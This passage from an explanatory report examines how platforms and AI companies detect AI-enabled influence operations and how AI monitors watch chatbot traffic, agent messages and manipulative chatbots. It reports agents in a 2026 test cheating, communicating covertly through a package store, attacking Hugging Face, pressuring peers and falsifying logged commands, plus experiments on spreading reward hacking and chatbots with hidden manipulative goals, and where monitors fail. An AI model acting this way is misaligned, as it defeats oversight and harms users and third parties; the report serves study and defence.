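| VKontakte (a Russian network) | 96% | 30% |
| X | 82% | 57% |
| YouTube | 55% | 44% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 0% |
| Facebook | 39% | 21% |
| Instagram | 22% | 16% |
| TikTok | 4% | 17% or 32% (the study gives both) |

On average, the platforms removed 50.4% of the accounts, up from 13% in the 2024 test. This average weights the seven rates equally, so the share of all 30,011 accounts removed could differ if the sellers used more accounts on some platforms than on others.

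Removing an account doesn't necessarily remove the engagement it produced. VKontakte deleted nearly all the accounts but left most of their engagement in place, and Bluesky deleted over half the accounts but none of the engagement. For an operator who wants a post to look popular, keeping the engagement matters more than keeping the accounts.

These rates come closest to measuring recall in the field evidence, but there is no comparable measure of precision. VKontakte could have reached 96% by deleting suspicious accounts freely, and the test included no innocent accounts to show whether those were being deleted too.

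The rates probably also overstate how well platforms catch influence operations. The purchased accounts were spam bots that mostly promoted cryptocurrency scams and commercial products, although some also amplified political posts or followed pages that praise China's military. An account that promotes many things for many customers gives a platform many chances to notice it. Cyabra, a company that analyses fake accounts and contributed to the study, describes newer accounts that write relevant comments under posts by journalists and influencers. The purchase test didn't cover these. On the other hand, a platform might leave a fake like visible but ignore it when ranking posts, which the test would count as a failure.

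When the researchers reported a sample of the accounts, no platform removed more than a quarter within five days, and X removed 2.5%. TikTok removed the fake engagement from the posts the researchers showed it but not from the others. It could evidently recognise the activity once someone pointed it out, but its routine monitoring had missed it.

The researchers also bought equal amounts of engagement for AI-generated and manually created posts. In the first 72 hours, the engagement arrived faster for the AI-generated posts on X and Instagram, and for the manual posts on Facebook, YouTube and VKontakte. The researchers infer that the last three platforms are better at countering manipulation that involves AI-generated posts. That inference seems weak to me, because delivery speed also depends on the sellers, and the comparison doesn't cover what the platforms removed later.

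Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues were able to automate posting on all seven platforms. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote the posts, other AI tools made the pictures and videos, and a scheduling service published everything without anyone intervening. Two months after the experiment began, Bluesky had removed all four of the researchers' own accounts there, and X had removed two.

### Five campaigns that used ChatGPT

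OpenAI's reports from June, August and October 2026 describe five campaigns. OpenAI rates most of them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. A rating of 1 means the activity stays on one platform and finds no real audience.

| Campaign | What OpenAI saw in ChatGPT | What happened elsewhere | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese posts about electricity prices (June) | Comments, comic strips, work reports | Posting by probably fake X accounts | None given |
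| Chinese posts about tariffs and technology (June) | Comments, cartoons, work reports | A false story on X about stolen ChatGPT data | 1 |
| Russian promotion of an institute (August) | Posts, replies, logos | A website full of copied articles | Low 3 |
| Russian research centre in Latin America (October) | Mostly internal reports | Research by local staff, stories in the press | 5 |
| Iranian articles under false names (October) | Edited articles, pitches to editors, comments | Publication by about a dozen outlets | 4 for articles, 2 for comments |

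OpenAI doesn't say what first drew its attention to the two Chinese campaigns, but once it was looking, it learned a lot about the operators from their prompts. The people behind the electricity posts probably worked for a private technology company that served provincial governments, and they asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins on several platforms. A user in the tariff campaign called its accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform with coordinated comments.

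OpenAI's models hadn't written any of the posts spreading the story about stolen ChatGPT data, so the company couldn't detect them by monitoring how its models were used. Its investigators found the accounts from their public behaviour on X, and X suspended the accounts independently. Neither campaign attracted much attention, and most of the posts OpenAI found got little or no visible response.

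The August case began with AI-generated social media posts, which led investigators to the supposed institute in Israel. One operator had also asked ChatGPT to make logos for a dozen Telegram channels and summarize their posts in Russian, which connected the channels to the operation. Typical posts had few views, but the channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI considers the audience small and the infrastructure more significant. A very basic check would have caught some of that infrastructure. *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reports that the institute listed at least three of the think tank's current or former experts as affiliates, and none of them had ever heard of it.

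OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October, covers campaigns that reached further. The Russian campaign ran a "Social Research Center" in Latin America through an invented person, Mia Clark. The center's local employees apparently did honest research without knowing whom they worked for. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models to create campaign content, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). But Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that they also used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings.

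The operators' reports to their superior exposed activity that nobody had publicly tied to Russia (Huo, 2026, *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*). In one report, they described posing as the local education authority and emailing schools in Lima to tell them to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. But the operators sometimes claimed credit for unrelated events, so their reports are better evidence of what they tried than of what they achieved.

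The Iranian operators used seven false names to pitch editors articles about the conflict between Iran and the United States. Antoniuk reports that nearly 100 of these articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026, so the campaign had been publishing for over a year before OpenAI exposed it. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers, though the follower count doesn't show how many people read the articles. The operators' batches of social media comments drew little response.

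The campaigns with the widest reach were also the hardest to detect by the methods described so far. When an editor publishes an article under a single byline, there is no coordinated activity for a coordination detector to find, and an internal report would lack the features that a propaganda classifier is built to flag. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to OpenAI, among the 30 covert operations the company has exposed in two and a half years, those that got material into real media also tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts.

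These cases don't show how well OpenAI's software works on its own. The reports mostly describe what investigators found, and they don't give how many accounts the software flagged or how many of those flags were wrong.

Each AI company also sees only its own part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that Anthropic exposed an operation by people OpenAI had banned a year earlier, and that OpenAI made the connection only because Anthropic published the details. Bans don't necessarily end a campaign. In 2025, OpenAI found a Russian group using its models to promote a news brand called Newstop Africa, after reporting on similar activity the year before.

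### The experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They didn't tell the forum, although its rules require users to disclose AI-written comments. The accounts used invented identities, including those of a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. For some comments, a second model had used the original poster's earlier posts to guess their age, sex and politics. Users gave the comments more than 100 "deltas", the forum's mark for a changed mind.

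The experiment came to light because the researchers told the moderators about it after collecting their data. The moderators informed users in late April 2025. In a draft paper, the researchers wrote that no user had said they suspected AI had written the comments. Reddit's chief legal officer said the company had detected many of the fake accounts, but enough remained active for the experiment to run for four months.

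Most detectors would have struggled to catch the experiment's accounts. The accounts argued for different positions in different discussions, so they shared no message or link, and a researcher checked the comments before posting them. Long, well-argued comments from strangers are also normal on the forum. A real campaign would normally have to repeat itself more, so this was a harder test than most.

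### The 2026 midterms

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, an X account posted a video that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of misconduct. The video was probably made with AI. More than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Graphika, a social network analysis company, and other researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian group that had spread a similar false story about Minnesota's governor, Tim Walz, in the previous election.

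X acted fairly quickly, but the claim had already spread beyond the platform. The next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated it when NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, asked about it. AI Overview cited sources that didn't mention the matter. The Council on Foreign Relations attributes the chatbots' answers to a lack of reliable reporting at the time. Storm-1516 may not have been targeting chatbots.

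Software that monitors accounts on X can't detect this kind of spread, but outsiders can detect it without a company's permission or data by asking chatbots about new rumours, as NewsGuard did.

It's also hard to tell how many people such videos reach. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg investigation that found Russian operators using bots to inflate the view counts of invented posts about celebrities and Democratic candidates. Some were fabricated clips of actors such as Robert De Niro and Julia Roberts attacking Democrats. In the StratCom test, €10 bought about 156,000 views on X, so 850,000 would cost about €55. A view count is therefore poor evidence of a real audience, though this doesn't show that anybody bought views for the Talarico video.

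### Why takedown counts can't give recall

Recall is the share of all operations that a company catches, so calculating it requires knowing how many the company missed. OpenAI has exposed 30 operations, but nobody knows how many it missed. Its recall would be 75% if it missed 10 and 10% if it missed 270, and its reports would look the same in both cases. A rise in the number exposed could mean that detection improved or that there were more operations to find.

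Published cases aren't a representative sample even of what companies catch. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) states that its cases are the most notable and novel the company has found and aren't typical. This selection bias is in addition to the bias in takedown labels towards clumsy campaigns.

Ecologists have a method for estimating how many animals they haven't seen, and in principle it could work here. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later check how many of a second catch carry marks. Suppose one company finds 30 operations, a second independently finds 20, and 5 are on both lists. The second company found 5 of the first one's 30, or a sixth, so its 20 are probably about a sixth of the total:

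estimated total = 30 × 20 / 5 = 120

Together the companies would have found 45 of about 120 operations.

The estimate is reliable only if the two searches are independent, which is doubtful here. Companies share leads, and careless operators are easier for every company to catch. Both make the overlap larger and the estimated total too low. Operators who use only one company's model make the overlap smaller and the estimate too high. The companies would also have to agree on what counts as one operation, which is difficult when the same contractor returns with new accounts or runs several campaigns for different clients.

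Running a detector on real posts doesn't reveal the total number of covert campaigns either. In *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, Grimme (2026) planted AI-written messages in real data and recovered clear traces of the planted campaigns by grouping suspicious messages by user, time and topic. When applied to posts about the 2024 American presidential election, the method found increasing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity. But the election posts weren't labeled, so the results can't show how many campaigns the method missed.

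Planting campaigns on live platforms would directly measure recall, the share of campaigns that get detected, at least for the kind of campaign planted. The StratCom researchers did this with non-political spam. A realistic political test would have to deceive real users, as the Zurich researchers did, unless a platform ran it in a closed part of its own service.

### What outside researchers can get

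Researchers could check more of the platforms' work if they had the data, but in several ways their access has worsened over the past few years. X ended free access to its data feed for researchers in 2023. In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to track public posts on Facebook and Instagram, and its replacement is open only to approved applicants. The platforms' own reports don't supply the missing data. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that X's latest enforcement report covered 2024 and that Meta counted removed fake accounts for Facebook but not for Instagram. TikTok published the most detail on covert operations and was the only platform that agreed to discuss the results of the test.

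As of December 2026, the strongest legal right to platform data is Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act. It applies to platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers who meet certain conditions can request public data, such as posts and view counts, and the company must provide it without undue delay.

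A separate procedure, open since 29 October 2025, covers data that isn't public. A researcher applies to a national regulator, often Ireland's, because many large platforms have their European headquarters there. The regulator checks the researcher's independence, funding and data security, and can then require the platform to hand over the data. The data could include records of how the platform moderated content, which outsiders would need in order to study its mistakes. A platform can ask the regulator to change the request if it doesn't have the data or if sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets.

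Enforcement has so far concerned researchers' simpler right, access to public data. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made their procedures for requesting this data too burdensome. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access.

The right to non-public data covers only research on risks within the EU, so a study of the Texas Senate race alone wouldn't qualify. An AI company has to open its records only for services the Commission has designated. A platform can hand over only the data it holds, which won't include labels for operations it never noticed.

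## AI systems that monitor the communications of other AI systems

People can read only a small part of what AI systems write, so other AI systems read some of it. An AI company can run classifiers on its own models' conversations. A monitor can read the messages that AI agents exchange while they work. A person's own AI assistant can screen what other AI systems tell that person.

### A company reading its own models' traffic

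A classifier that reads a chatbot's conversations as they happen can block a reply or refer the account to investigators. It can also hinder legitimate users. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to study a hacking incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI's filters against hacking interfered with the work until the company switched them off for METR's investigators.

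Such a classifier checks only for what its developers had in mind. Anthropic built a tool to learn what else people do with Claude without having staff read their chats. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues introduced it in *Clio* (2024), and Anthropic has since renamed it Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes how three outside research groups used it to study about 250,000 conversations each.

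Researchers write a set of questions, and Claude answers them for every conversation in the sample. If a question has fixed answers, such as yes or no, the software counts them. Otherwise it groups similar answers into clusters, and Claude writes a short description of each. The software drops clusters with too few conversations or accounts. Researchers receive the descriptions and totals but never a conversation. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) used the tool to sort 249,834 conversations by criteria including how much was at stake and how much control the user kept. In over half of them, people had handed Claude work with serious consequences.

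A researcher studying influence operations could have Claude answer, for each conversation, whether the user wants posts in the voice of an invented person, and then count the yes answers. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if a question assumes there is a problem, Claude will find one in every conversation. "How did the assistant manipulate the user?" would therefore turn up manipulation everywhere unless "nothing notable" were an allowed answer. Cluster descriptions also tend to give the worst reading, and ordinary agreement may be described as "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic recommends using fixed answers to measure how common a harm is, and clusters only to see what it looks like.

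Mistakes are hard to catch because nobody compares the answers with the conversations. The outside groups first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's traffic. In their study of distorted beliefs, Sharma and colleagues did check Claude's severity ratings against people's, and over 95% were within one level. That test is lenient because the scale has only four levels, from none to severe. A model that always answered "mild" would be within one level on every conversation that people hadn't rated severe. The study also screened out users with malicious intent, so we can learn little about influence operators from its figures.

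The rules that protect privacy also hide small operations. If a cluster needs at least 50 conversations, an activity must make up at least 0.02% of a sample of 250,000 to get its own cluster. An operation behind 1 in every 10,000 conversations would contribute only about 25 to that sample, even though it would hold 10,000 conversations a day on a service that handles 100 million. Anthropic's teams can analyse millions of conversations, which lowers the share an activity needs, but the company plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially in future studies. The outside studies also left out business customers and software that connects to Claude directly, and an operator would probably use such software to automate a campaign.

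When clusters reveal misuse, Anthropic passes the aggregated results to its Safeguards team. The team learns what to look for, but it still has to find the accounts by other means.

Clio's privacy protection is not formally guaranteed. According to *Urania* (2025), it depends partly on how well language models follow instructions to leave out personal details. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) ran a local copy of Clio on invented medical chats and extracted private details from them. They dispute that Anthropic's privacy audit rules out such leaks.

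Differential privacy, a mathematical standard, does give a guarantee. It limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any published result:

P(result with the person's data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it)

Under differential privacy with ε = 1, including or leaving out one person can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely. Software achieves this by adding random noise to the totals. If each person can change one total by at most one, noise of about one is enough, so a total of 3,000 barely changes but a total of 2 may be meaningless.

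*Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes a Google system in which a language model sorts transcripts from a voice-recording app by topic inside a sealed part of a server's processor. Only totals leave it, with random noise added to provide a privacy guarantee called differential privacy. Outsiders can check that the server runs the published code, though such hardware has known weaknesses. *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) extends the guarantee to written summaries by applying it to the clusters and keywords before a language model writes anything. A regulator could use these systems to learn how common a kind of request is, but by design they can't identify who made it.

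### Messages between agents

A monitor of AI agents would read what they send one another and hold back a message, alert a person or stop an agent. Agents have influenced one another on a large scale in at least one real incident. In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared store of software packages. METR found that they posted over 70,000 messages and files in six days, mostly about how to cheat on the test.

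About 700 of these agents later attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for clues about how the test was scored. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but cited helping their peers as a reason to take part.

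A few agents had a lot of influence. One sent roughly a tenth of all work assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received a task that could be traced to it. Others looked for recruits with little computing budget left and pressed them to risk their own scores for the group, arguing that those scores were already worthless. An OpenAI researcher noted that some training had rewarded agents for working together, which may be why they complied so readily.

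The incident doesn't show how much of this behaviour the messages caused, since all the agents had similar tasks and many of them were impossible. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) isolated that effect in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test, which it could pass only by cheating in a way its instructions forbade. Working alone, 7% of agents running on one OpenAI model cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

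Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and nothing was marked as accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheats cheated anyway, even though the cheats were nearly always marked as rejected. A monitor would therefore have to hold every message until it had been checked, so that it could stop harmful ones before other agents read them.

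Warnings from honest agents worked better. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning cut this to 12, and a second cut it to 2. But once a cheat was marked as accepted in the record, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

A monitor that searched for persuasive language would have missed most of this cheating, because the agents were following an example that worked. When the cheater also posted a message recommending the cheat, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 without the message. In the simulated political campaign by Orlando and colleagues, agents likewise copied teammates' successful posts. Vaid's results come from programming problems with one faulty test, and it isn't known whether agents would copy ways of manipulating people as readily.

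METR's difficulties suggest what records a monitor would need. The agents had chosen their own names, so the investigators had to match messages to transcripts to work out who had written what. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so they had to reconstruct those too. A monitor would work much better if the platform gave each agent a fixed identity, linked to the person or company responsible for it, and recorded the time of every action. Vaid's results suggest also recording what each agent read, because exposure alone can change an agent's behaviour.

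The log must cover every place where agents can leave something for others to find. The July messages were folder names in the package store, among millions of other entries, so a monitor of the agents' approved channels would have missed them all. The system must also prevent agents from altering the log, because in about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some of the commands they appeared to run.

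Even so, METR could reconstruct most of what happened, and it estimates that it had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. But one company owned all these agents and the store they used. If agents from several companies ran a covert campaign together, no single log would show the whole exchange, and matching the logs would require agent identities that all the companies recognised.

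### An assistant that warns its user

A monitor on the user's side can read the messages the user receives, whichever company's model wrote them. It would check each message for manipulative tactics and warn the user, who then decides what to do. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tested such warnings on 488 people who asked a chatbot for everyday advice, such as how to manage money. The chatbot had a hidden, harmful goal, for example steering people towards risky investments.

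After the third reply, 238 of the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small label marked each reply that used a manipulative tactic. Clicking on the reply highlighted the manipulative phrase, named the tactic and explained the hidden incentive behind it. Participants who got no warnings moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal on a 100-point scale, compared with 3.3 points for those who got them.

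But the warnings in the experiment came from a plan the chatbot wrote before each reply, naming the tactic and incentive it would use, so no system had to detect manipulation. A real manipulator would not disclose such a plan. The researchers tried replacing the plan with a language model that read only the conversation, but abandoned the approach. On 100 replies, the model's agreement with two human annotators (Cohen's kappa) was between 0.01 and 0.11, barely above chance. The annotators' agreement with each other was only 0.35 to 0.49. Zero-shot judges also did poorly at recognising exploitative sales talk.

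The drop from 15.3 to 3.3 points therefore shows the effect that warnings can have when they are nearly always right. Because the experiment tested all the parts together, the opening notice may have caused most of the drop and the labels very little. If so, a crude detector might protect people from a manipulative chatbot just as well. It would also make them trust honest chatbots less, because the warnings lowered people's trust that the chatbot meant well from 5.0 to 3.5 on a seven-point scale. The experiment did not test false warnings on an honest chatbot, so the size of that harm is unknown.

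Warned people also resisted less than one might expect. About 40% of their messages went along with the chatbot, and fewer than 5% challenged its motives. The more often they went along, the further they tended to move towards its goal, though those who went along often may just have been easier to convince.

An assistant that protects one person has little data to learn from. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a way to pool results from many phones without collecting anybody's messages. Android already runs classifiers for unwanted content on the phone. Under the new scheme, each phone encrypts its report so that Google can decrypt only the sum over many phones, with noise added. Google plans to use the scheme to measure how well its safety classifiers work.

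The same method could count how often a particular chatbot brings up a political subject unprompted. No single user would notice a rise from 1% to 3% of conversations, but it would be obvious in the totals from a million phones. Checking whether warnings were correct would be harder, because people can confirm that a picture was unwanted but may not know that they have been manipulated.

### Five tests of whether this can work

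None of the three arrangements passes every test below, and they fail in different places.

A company's classifiers miss any model that an operator runs privately or gets from another company. Companies also don't always monitor everything they could. OpenAI had deliberately switched off its hacking filters for the July test, and METR thinks the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. The user's assistant has the best coverage because it can check a message without knowing which model wrote it, but it protects only people who install it.

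An AI company can't see what its users post elsewhere, and it can miss messages between its own agents. In July, some agents also passed files through outside services. End-to-end encryption prevents both AI companies and the platform carrying a private chat from reading it. Software on the user's phone can read the messages after decryption, but many people object to any scanning of private messages.

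An AI monitor may share blind spots with the agents it monitors. METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read transcripts that were often millions of words long, and about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol often described events from the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, and the model's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second copy of the model, asked to review the account, suggested that it made the behaviour sound too worrying. METR found no sign that the model was lying, but isn't confident that METR would have noticed if it was.

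A monitor from another developer might miss different violations. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, while the OpenAI models often copied the cheat. But Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so switching developers doesn't guarantee a better monitor. The kind of violation probably matters more than the developer. Vaid's reviewer caught nearly every cheat because the rule was clear and the evidence was in the code, but manipulation is rarely that clear-cut.

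**Cost.** AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of a word. If a message averages 500 tokens, a million messages contain 500 million. The table uses two example prices, one for a small model and one for a large one, and leaves out the cost of the monitor's answers:

| What the monitor reads | At $0.10 per million tokens | At $5 per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Each message alone | $50 | $2,500 |
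| Each message plus 10,000 tokens of earlier conversation | $1,050 | $52,500 |

A company can have the small model read every message in context and pass 2% of them to the large one, for about $2,100 per million messages. It can also have the monitor read each conversation once, after it ends. This costs about as much as reading each message alone, but it's too late to block anything. Human review is the larger expense. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of a million innocent messages, and a reviewer paid $30 an hour spends ten minutes on each, checking them costs about $50,000.

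Investigating an incident costs far more than screening. METR used roughly $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free, to analyse about 1,300 transcripts. That is about $300 per transcript, or nearly $6 per message or file on the board. An AI company can afford routine screening, but an outside group could hardly afford a deep investigation without the company's help.

Whoever runs the monitor decides what it looks for and who hears about the results. Anthropic acknowledges that a handful of companies hold the data on how people use AI. It chose the three outside groups itself, paid for the analysis and reviewed the results before releasing them. The groups were free to publish findings that embarrassed the company, and Anthropic withheld or altered less than 5% of the material in each study.

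OpenAI gave METR over a thousand transcripts, but it also set the dates under investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says it stands by its conclusions, but that some of its drafting and redaction decisions were affected by concern that the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. When a company publishes code that outsiders can verify, as in Google's system, they don't have to rely as much on its word about how it handles the data, but the company still chooses the questions.

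A user's assistant could be the most independent of the three, provided the user can choose who makes it. If the same company makes both the chatbot and the assistant that screens it, that company decides whether its own product triggers a warning.

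## False accusations, surveillance and the law

Detectors make more mistakes about some communities than others. In the experiment that hid invented campaigns among real Telegram channels, a threshold low enough to catch 80% of the hardest campaign's channels also flagged 16.6% of the real ones. Antonakaki and Ioannidis had labelled each real channel's political perspective, so they could check which groups were affected. The table shows the share of real channels wrongly flagged by the detector that compares meanings, and by the one that compares wording during the war between Iran and Israel. They give figures for the wording detector for only three groups.

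| Community | Meaning detector, quiet campaign | Wording detector, wartime |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative geopolitics | 30% | – |
| Open-source intelligence (channels that collect public reports and footage) | 29% | 56% |
| Aligned with Iran | 27% | – |
| Pro-Russian | 16% | – |
| Palestinian/Arab | 2% | 8% |
| Israeli | 0% | 62.5% |

Only eight of the channels were Israeli, so 62.5% means five channels. With a sample that small, the true rate could be from about 24% to 91%, and the 0% result is compatible with a true rate of 30%. The two columns also differ in detector, campaign and period, so it isn't clear which of these caused the reversal for Israeli channels. The open-source intelligence channels did badly in both tests.

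These errors can occur even if the software has no political bias. Antonakaki and Ioannidis found that the channels most at risk were those that relay the same sources or echo one another. Their posts match one another as a campaign's would, even though nobody coordinated them.

People persuaded by a campaign also resemble its members, as the simulated version of Telegram showed. The persuaded channels mostly wrote their own posts and rarely forwarded the campaign's, so there was little evidence of who had copied whom. A platform that banned these channels would be punishing the campaign's targets.

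A platform could equalise the error rates by setting a separate threshold for each community. But it would then miss more campaigns in communities whose members post alike, and operators would have a reason to pose as members of those communities. The platform would also need a record of its users' politics, which is a serious intrusion.

### Public posts, chats with AI and private messages

Analysing public posts is the least intrusive form of monitoring, because people chose to publish them. But a program that reads ten years of someone's posts can infer their religion, health and friendships, which is much more than the single opinion a stranger would learn from one post.

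Conversations with an AI assistant are more intimate. In the interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026), almost all participants said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathetic. One had talked to a chatbot at length about grieving for their father. Most took no steps to protect their privacy in such conversations. The AI company has to process these messages to answer them, so the privacy question is what else it does with them and who else can see them.

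Scanning messages between people is more intrusive, because it adds a third party that neither person is addressing. If the messages are end-to-end encrypted, scanning also requires weakening the encryption or checking the messages on users' devices.

Most of the coordination detectors described earlier need only public posts or account data that platforms already hold. Detecting a chatbot that steers its users requires access to conversations, but auditors can generate many of these by posing as customers. The case for reading private messages is therefore weakest for public campaigns, the kind that platforms most often expose.

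### Chilling effects

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid lawful speech or reading because they fear the consequences. In 2016 the legal scholar Jonathon Penney published a study comparing traffic to 48 terrorism-related Wikipedia articles before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how much internet data American intelligence agencies were collecting. Views fell by nearly 30%. Interest in terrorism may have declined for other reasons, but the drop was abrupt.

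In an experiment published in 2016, the communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff showed 255 people an invented Facebook post about American air strikes. Before reading it, some of them, chosen at random, saw a reminder that the National Security Agency monitors what citizens do online. The reminder made people less willing to voice an opinion they thought others rejected, mainly if they considered such monitoring justified.

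Both studies concern a spy agency, and a platform's search for fake accounts may frighten people much less. *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure* (2026) examined a milder situation. Participants described how a fictional Reddit user would respond to an AI estimate of how identifiable a post made its author. In 80 responses, the user edited the risky passages. The researchers also had categories for more drastic reactions, such as deleting the post or leaving Reddit. The responses are guesses about an invented person, and the tool was meant to help the person posting, but they suggest that people can change what they write even when nobody threatens them.

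The interviews about chatbots seem to show the opposite, since people kept confiding in the chatbots. Perhaps they didn't expect anyone to read the conversations. If so, a well-publicised monitoring programme could discourage people from asking for help with grief, illness or debt.

### Governments that monitor lawful speech

The most serious accounts of self-censorship come from people who could be deported for what they post. In October 2025 three American labour unions, including the United Auto Workers (UAW), sued the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security. UAW's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the departments use AI to search the posts of noncitizens living lawfully in the country for views the government dislikes, including hostility to American culture and comments making light of the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk.

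Bloomberg Law's *Unions Sue Over Trump Targeting Visa Holders’ Online Speech* (2025) reports the unions' claim that the monitoring has chilled the speech of thousands of members. According to their complaint, union members deleted their accounts, gave up leadership roles and hesitated to attend union events, and some American citizens stopped speaking out online for fear of drawing attention to noncitizen relatives and friends.

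These are allegations, and members may have been reacting more to arrests and public threats than to the software. But officials have confirmed part of what is alleged. The complaint cites a July 2025 post by Stephen Miller, a senior White House adviser, about continuous work to find and revoke the visas of foreigners who "espouse hatred for America or its people". EFF (2026), a digital rights group whose lawyers represent the unions, reported that a federal judge allowed the case to proceed on 1 October 2026 without deciding whether the allegations are true.

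In a related case, a federal court in Massachusetts found after a nine-day trial that the secretaries of state and homeland security had deliberately chilled pro-Palestinian speech by noncitizens. The court declared the deportation policy unconstitutional on 22 January 2026, according to *Landmark Ruling Blocks Ideological Deportation Policy Targeting Pro-Palestine Scholars* by the AAUP, the professors' association that brought the case. An appeals court has since suspended the part of the order that would have helped members challenge changes to their immigration status, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. ACLU of Maine's *AAUP v. Rubio* listed the appeal as active in August 2026. The ruling concerns arrests and deportations, not monitoring software, but it shows what a government can do once it has identified people who hold a particular view.

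Monitoring software is also easy to repurpose. A zero-shot judge takes its instructions in ordinary language, so an agency could turn a search for covert Russian propaganda into a search for criticism of the government by rewriting one sentence.

People who study manipulation can become targets too. In March 2026, a group of technology researchers sued the State Department over its policy of denying or revoking noncitizens' visas because of their work involving social media platforms, as Bloomberg Law's *State Department Sued Over Visa Policy Tied to Social Media Work* (2026) reports. A judge later temporarily blocked the policy, finding that the group would probably show that the policy unlawfully targeted people for protected views and work, according to Law360's *DC Judge Stays State Dept. 'Censorship' Policy*.

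### What European law allows

The European Union's Digital Services Act prevents governments from imposing a general duty on platforms to monitor what users post or to search for signs of illegal activity, but it doesn't stop a platform from choosing to scan everything. Very large platforms must also assess and reduce risks to elections, including those from fake and automated accounts, which they could hardly do without some monitoring.

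The Act also requires a platform to explain its reasons when it restricts users for breaking the law or its own rules, and to disclose whether software found the post or made the decision. This applies when the platform removes a post, suspends an account or shows a post to fewer people. A platform therefore can't normally reduce the reach of suspicious political accounts in secret. The requirement doesn't cover deceptive commercial content posted in bulk.

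Users have at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform can't leave the decision on a complaint to software alone. They can also turn to an independent dispute body, whose decisions don't bind the platform. These rights help more when the platform gives specific reasons. A volunteer accused only of "inauthentic behaviour" has little to rebut, but a detailed explanation would tell a real operator what to change to avoid detection.

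Separate EU rules protect the confidentiality of private messages. Since 2021 a temporary exception has let providers voluntarily scan messages for child sexual abuse material. *We say no to Big Tech mass snooping on our messages!* (2026), an open letter from EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, says that the European Parliament wanted the exception to "elapse permanently" after its first extension. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reports that in July 2026 EU countries nevertheless adopted another temporary regime, which lasts until 2028 and exempts end-to-end encrypted apps.

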